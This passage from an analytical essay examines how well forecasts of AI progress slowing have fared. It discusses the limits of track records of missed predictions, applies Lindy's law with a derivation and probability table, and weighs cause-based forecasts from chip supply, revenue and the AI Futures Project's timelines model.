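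Some of the pessimists' beliefs were reasonable. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a substantially better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining. But he took the year's results as evidence for continued fast progress and against the idea that AI had reached "the top of the sigmoid shortly after GPT-4". Wiblin adds that the obstacles people talked about that autumn, such as models' inability to keep learning after training, were still there when the agents got better at programming.

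The claims of 2017–18 and the reports of late 2024 had turned out the same way. In both cases there was evidence that one method or one kind of task was yielding smaller gains, but the field's overall pace held up or increased.

### How much a record of misses can prove

Astral Codex Ten collected its examples to argue that predictions of a slowdown always fail, so the examples alone can't establish that. It listed them under the heading of a hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, with the curve Ge and his colleagues fitted to METR's data in first place. Nobody keeps a similar list of trends that flattened when predicted.

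A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By mid-August, five of its 12 predictions had been settled, and four of those had predicted progress too early. The misses included claims that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The only correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

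This fits Todd's findings better than it seems, because he also found company leaders too optimistic. People who publicize their predictions tend to make bold ones, while panelists who must give a number tend to stay near the last trend they trust. A forecast that missed its date may also have missed by only a little. According to Wiblin, Anthropic said by the middle of 2026 that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, so for Anthropic the forecast about programming was too early by perhaps a year or so.

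These forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose ten forecasts each have an even chance of being too low. If they are independent, all ten will be too low about once in a thousand times. If they all depend on whether the faster pace of 2024 continues, all ten will be too low about half the time. Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that the recent misses are much closer to the second case. The solar projections have the same problem, since the twenty editions shared one mistaken assumption and so can't be counted as separate tests of sigmoids.

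Many claims are too vague to score. "Diminishing returns" and "hitting a wall" come without a date or a number, and no outcome could disprove "all exponentials become sigmoids." Even a forecast with a date may be hard to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined it partly as matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. AI has now settled famous questions in mathematics but can't design an evaluation that METR's staff find useful, so people could argue for a long time about whether the forecast came true.

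In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checks Zitron's arguments as well as his results, because someone can be right every time for bad reasons or wrong despite sound ones. In November 2024 Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. His argument was already weak at the time, because it relied on an outside firm's estimate of a fall in Facebook's users that Meta's own figures didn't show.

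People have repeatedly mistaken trouble with one method, or one unimpressive release, for the end of the trend, so new claims based on similar evidence deserve suspicion. But these past mistakes can't show that the next claim is wrong, especially if the underlying causes have changed.

### Lindy's law

Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend. Under this rule, the trend should last about as long again as it already has. For example, if all you know about a geyser is when it last erupted, an eruption in the next hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would require you to have arrived at an extraordinary moment if it was 100,000 years ago.

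The rule follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. Let a be its age now and u the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely. The whole life is then a/u. The trend survives for more than s further years if a/u is greater than a + s, which means that u is less than a/(a + s). The chance of that is a/(a + s), so:

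chance that the trend ends within s years = s / (a + s)

If s equals a, the chance is one half, so the median remaining time equals the age. The mean remaining time is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long lifetimes.

Astral Codex Ten dates the trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. Other starting dates are just as defensible:

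| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet result, 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 26% |
| Large-scale training of language models, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.25 | 47% | 69% |

The answers differ almost fourfold because the first row is about deep learning as a whole, while the last is about the fast pace that came with one technique. That pace could end while deep learning keeps improving at its 2023 rate. The formula also covers any break in the trend, including an upward one, so the trend that began in 2019 arguably ended in 2024, when it got steeper.

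The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask after a disappointing or spectacular release whether a trend is about to end.

Still, Lindy's law does better than predicting a plateau every year. For a trend that lasts 40 years, the law's median forecast of the time remaining is too short during the first 20 years and too long during the last 20, while the annual plateau forecast is wrong until the end. Lindy's law wouldn't have helped much with airspeed, though. By 1976 airspeed had been climbing for 37 years, so the law would have given a 5% chance that the climb would stop within two years, and it stopped immediately.

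Astral Codex Ten uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof onto people who say AI will level off before some worrying point. It argues that they should either present a model of the causes or explain why the default doesn't apply. That is fair, but the same demand applies to optimists about continued progress, since the same table gives considerable odds of a break within five years.

### Forecasts from known causes

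A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can ask how long each driver will last. Todd argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and the software that lets models act as agents would all keep producing progress through 2028. So far all four have, though some of his numerical forecasts were too low.

A forecast based on chip production can put a date on a slowdown, which no curve fitted to test scores can do. Wiblin reports that the world's AI computing power is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20%. The rest of the growth has to come from better chips and from factories switching from other chips to AI chips. Suppose that chips improve by 35% a year, and that AI's share of production starts at 10% and doubles annually. With 20% more machines each year, AI computing power would then grow about 3.2-fold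 a year. After about three years and four months, AI would be using all the production, and growth would drop to about 1.6-fold a year. The starting share is invented, but a forecaster could look up the real one.

Wiblin estimates that companies will spend about $600 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026, and that these will have to bring in roughly that much revenue every year to pay off. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed on course for combined revenue of $200 billion a year by December. If revenue stops growing quickly, investors will have a reason to cut back, which would slow growth in compute.

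Forecasts based on causal arguments have also missed. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning became a large part of compute budgets, but METR's figures had shown no slowdown by November 2026. Greenblatt expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, then changed his mind, partly because he came to expect a large increase in training compute.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has the most detailed model of this kind. One of its milestones is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in three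 ways, using time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. The results were similar, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust.

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's assessment as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their methods had agreed partly because they all fed into the same model of how automation speeds up research. They examined that model's parameters and structure to find which assumption had failed, but reached no strong conclusion.
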